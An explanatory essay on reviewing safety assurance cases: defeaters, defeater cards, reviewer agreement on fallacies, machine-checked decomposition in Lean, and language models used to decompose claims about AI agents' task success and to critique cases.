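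Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The parent claim is that the light is OK. The subclaims are that the bulb, switch and wiring are each OK, and the side-claim is that nothing else needs considering. Suppose the author has good evidence for all of these.

A reviewer who feels uneasy about the list attaches the defeater "There are overlooked cases" to the side-claim. As with a list of hazards, the side-claim and the parent claim then count as unsupported, though not false, until someone deals with the defeater.

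The reviewer then realises that a light can work today and fail next week. This suggests three ways to support the defeater, any one of which would be enough: the bulb, the switch or the wiring might work now but fail soon. The electrician refutes the first by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. But nobody has evidence about how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the parent claim stays unsupported.

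One could look for that evidence or accept early failure as a residual risk, but Bloomfield and colleagues repair the case instead. They redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time, under a stated pattern of use, and split the new claim into a "now" branch and a "future" branch. They then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment for anyone who later has the same worry. The problem was in the wording of the parent claim, so adding a fourth part to the list would not have helped.

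All this depends on someone having the doubt. The software treats every step as sound unless a defeater points to it, so a case that nobody has criticised can look the same as one that has survived months of criticism. Published examples offer little guidance. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of two decades of papers, many of which presented part of an assurance case but mentioned no defeaters. The search yielded six usable safety arguments, including some by the researchers themselves.

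Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, in which they start from the claim that the light is faulty and try to refute every reason why it might be. This may make them more critical, but they still need a complete list of reasons, because refuting three shows that the light works only if there is no fourth.

### Defeater Cards

A doubt recorded in one line may mean little to someone who reads it two years later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and designed a form with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. Whoever fills in the form records the doubt, the assumptions behind it, the expertise of the people who raised it, when and where it matters, and what risk remains after the response.

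One of their cards is about a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The safety argument assumes that the drone detects other aircraft more reliably because it combines radio signals, radar and a camera. But combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, would reduce glare but not radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. A reviewer can notice the mismatch because the cause and the remedy are on the same page.

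Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors concentrate on minor doubts and leave out serious ones. A weak case could then look thoroughly reviewed because it has many completed cards.

### How much reviewers find

The 45 fallacies that Graydon and Rushby both cite come from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases, marked any reasoning that looked faulty, and then agreed on a final list. The table shows how many fallacies on that list each reviewer had found.

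| Safety case | Part they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, many of the fallacies were repeats of a single bad inference. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances, which explains much of the difference between the two reviewers' counts. The reviewers also disagreed about which passages in that case were ambiguous. Each marked two, with no overlap.

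The reviewers agreed most about properties that do not carry over from parts to whole. The airspace study contained two arguments, one of which split the claim that the airspace is safe by geographic region. Neither argument considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region, and both reviewers noticed this in both arguments. They did worse with omissions. The final list included five places where key evidence was missing, and only one reviewer had noticed each. These numbers are small, but it makes sense that a bad inference is easier to spot than missing evidence.

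Two reviewers can also miss the same fallacies. In the airspace case, reviewer A found ten fallacies, including half of the eight that reviewer B found. By the method that Potts and colleagues used for the warfarin clinic, A would therefore have found about half of all the fallacies, for a total of about 20. Together the reviewers found 14, so they may have missed about six in two pages.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their list of 33 common fallacies would help reviewers. Later evidence comes from a different task. Torin Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 172 defeaters, or doubts, for two assurance cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two reviewers rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why.

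Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For the "why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, one reviewer gave the top mark to 55 and the other to 50, but they gave the same mark to only 42, which is no more than chance would predict.

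Real reviews are harder than either of these exercises. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

Confirmation bias is also a risk, especially when authors review their own work. Someone who has spent a year on a list of hazards is likely to find reasons to think it is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues think the best defence is vigorous, sceptical debate, and want developers to raise doubts deliberately. It probably helps if the critics did not write the case and do not see each other's comments until they have finished their own.

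### Checking steps by machine

A computer can check a decomposition step if its claims are written in a formal language. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy and colleagues say that subclaims "refine" a parent claim if together they imply it, so each decomposition becomes a small theorem to prove.

One of their examples is about the order of events. The parent claim is "a before b", which means that whenever b happens, a has already happened. The author splits this claim into "a before c" and "c before b", where c is a third event. If b happens, the second subclaim implies that c has already happened, and the first implies that a happened before c. So a happened before b, and the step is sound whatever the three events are.

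At the level crossing, a could be the detector's signal, c the barriers coming down, and b a train entering the crossing. The proof still works, but the formal claim requires only that the barriers came down at some earlier time. If they come down for the first train of the morning, then rise and stay up all day, every later train still satisfies "barriers down before train enters". An engineer would want them to come down for each train, which requires a different formula. No proof checker can detect this mistake, because it lies in what the formula means at a real crossing. In an example that uses a model checker, Murphy and colleagues rely on expert opinion for the claim that the formal specification expresses the intended property.

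Formalising every step is expensive, so they prove reusable templates once in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. One of these is the domain decomposition described earlier, which is valid if the smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ cover the whole set S:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

Anyone who later uses the template has to establish only this condition and the subclaims. *PLACIDUS*, an earlier paper from the same group, prints the condition with the symbol reversed. An author who followed the printed version could split "safe in all weather" into the single subclaim "safe in sunshine" and call the list complete. Lean would reject a proof of the template with the condition reversed, because the template would be invalid, but a human reader could easily miss the mistake.

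Software can sometimes write the list as well. In another of the templates, a program searches a model of the system for every state that raises an alarm, and the author makes a subclaim about each state it finds. If the search works properly, the list includes every alarm in the model, but it could still omit an alarm in the real system that is missing from the model.

### Splits and doubts from language models

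In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had language models decompose the claim that an AI agent has completed its task. If the task was to fix a bug, the subclaims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the agent has introduced no new ones. The model keeps splitting the claims until it can compare each one with the record of what the agent did. It then estimates its confidence in each of these final claims and multiplies the estimates.

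King and colleagues took 300 of these trees and asked three language models whether the subclaims in each step implied the parent claim. For trees by GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 85% to 99% of steps passed on average, depending on the judge and the type of task. For trees by the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, 67% to 82% passed. A whole tree is less reliable than a single step because a gap can occur at any step. If each step has a 10% chance of a gap, independently of the others, a tree with five steps has only a 59% chance of having none. Two of the three judges had also built the trees, so they may have missed some of their own mistakes.

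The judges more often found subclaims that the parent claim did not need. Such subclaims can lower the model's confidence in an agent that has done its job, though they do not make the step unsound.

The trees brought Qwen's confidence that an agent had succeeded closer to the actual success rate. When Qwen stated its confidence without a tree, the average gap between the two was 18, 49 and 41 percentage points on three sets of tasks. With the trees, the gap fell to 9, 13 and 11 points. Rating the claims separately and multiplying the ratings helped more than drawing the tree. In a separate test, the gap was 35 points when Qwen built a tree and then gave one overall figure, and 10 points when it rated the claims separately and multiplied.

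Multiplying the subclaim scores always lowers the figures, so some of the improvement may just be a correction for overconfidence. In the same test, the full method ranked a successful run above a failed one about 68% of the time, compared with 73% when Qwen only reasoned about subclaims before giving a single figure. The method also cannot make up for an incomplete list, because a missing subclaim has no score to lower the total.

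Language models can also criticise a case that people have written. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but some of their comments were invented or too general to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better.

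The next stage, deciding which doubts (defeaters) are worth pursuing, is difficult to automate when experts disagree. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mostly on doubts that Viger's two reviewers had rated alike, and tested it on ones they had rated differently. They report a high overall accuracy score, but the program gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, while the reviewers gave it in 102 and 125. A program that gives nearly every doubt the top mark will not save a reviewer much time. Even so, an imperfect list of doubts can be useful, because dismissing a false alarm may take a few minutes and one good doubt may expose a missing hazard.

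### Questions to ask about any split

The order matters here, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly does the parent claim mean, in what conditions, and for how long?
2. Could the parent claim be false even if every subclaim were true? Try to describe how before reading the author's justification.
3. Where did the list come from, and what did a second, independent search add to it?
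4. Why should the property carry over from the parts to the whole, and how could the parts affect each other?
5. What single event, flaw or assumption could make several subclaims false together?
6. Do all the subclaims describe the same version of the system, in the same conditions?
7. Who has tried to prove the step wrong, and what happened to the doubts they raised?
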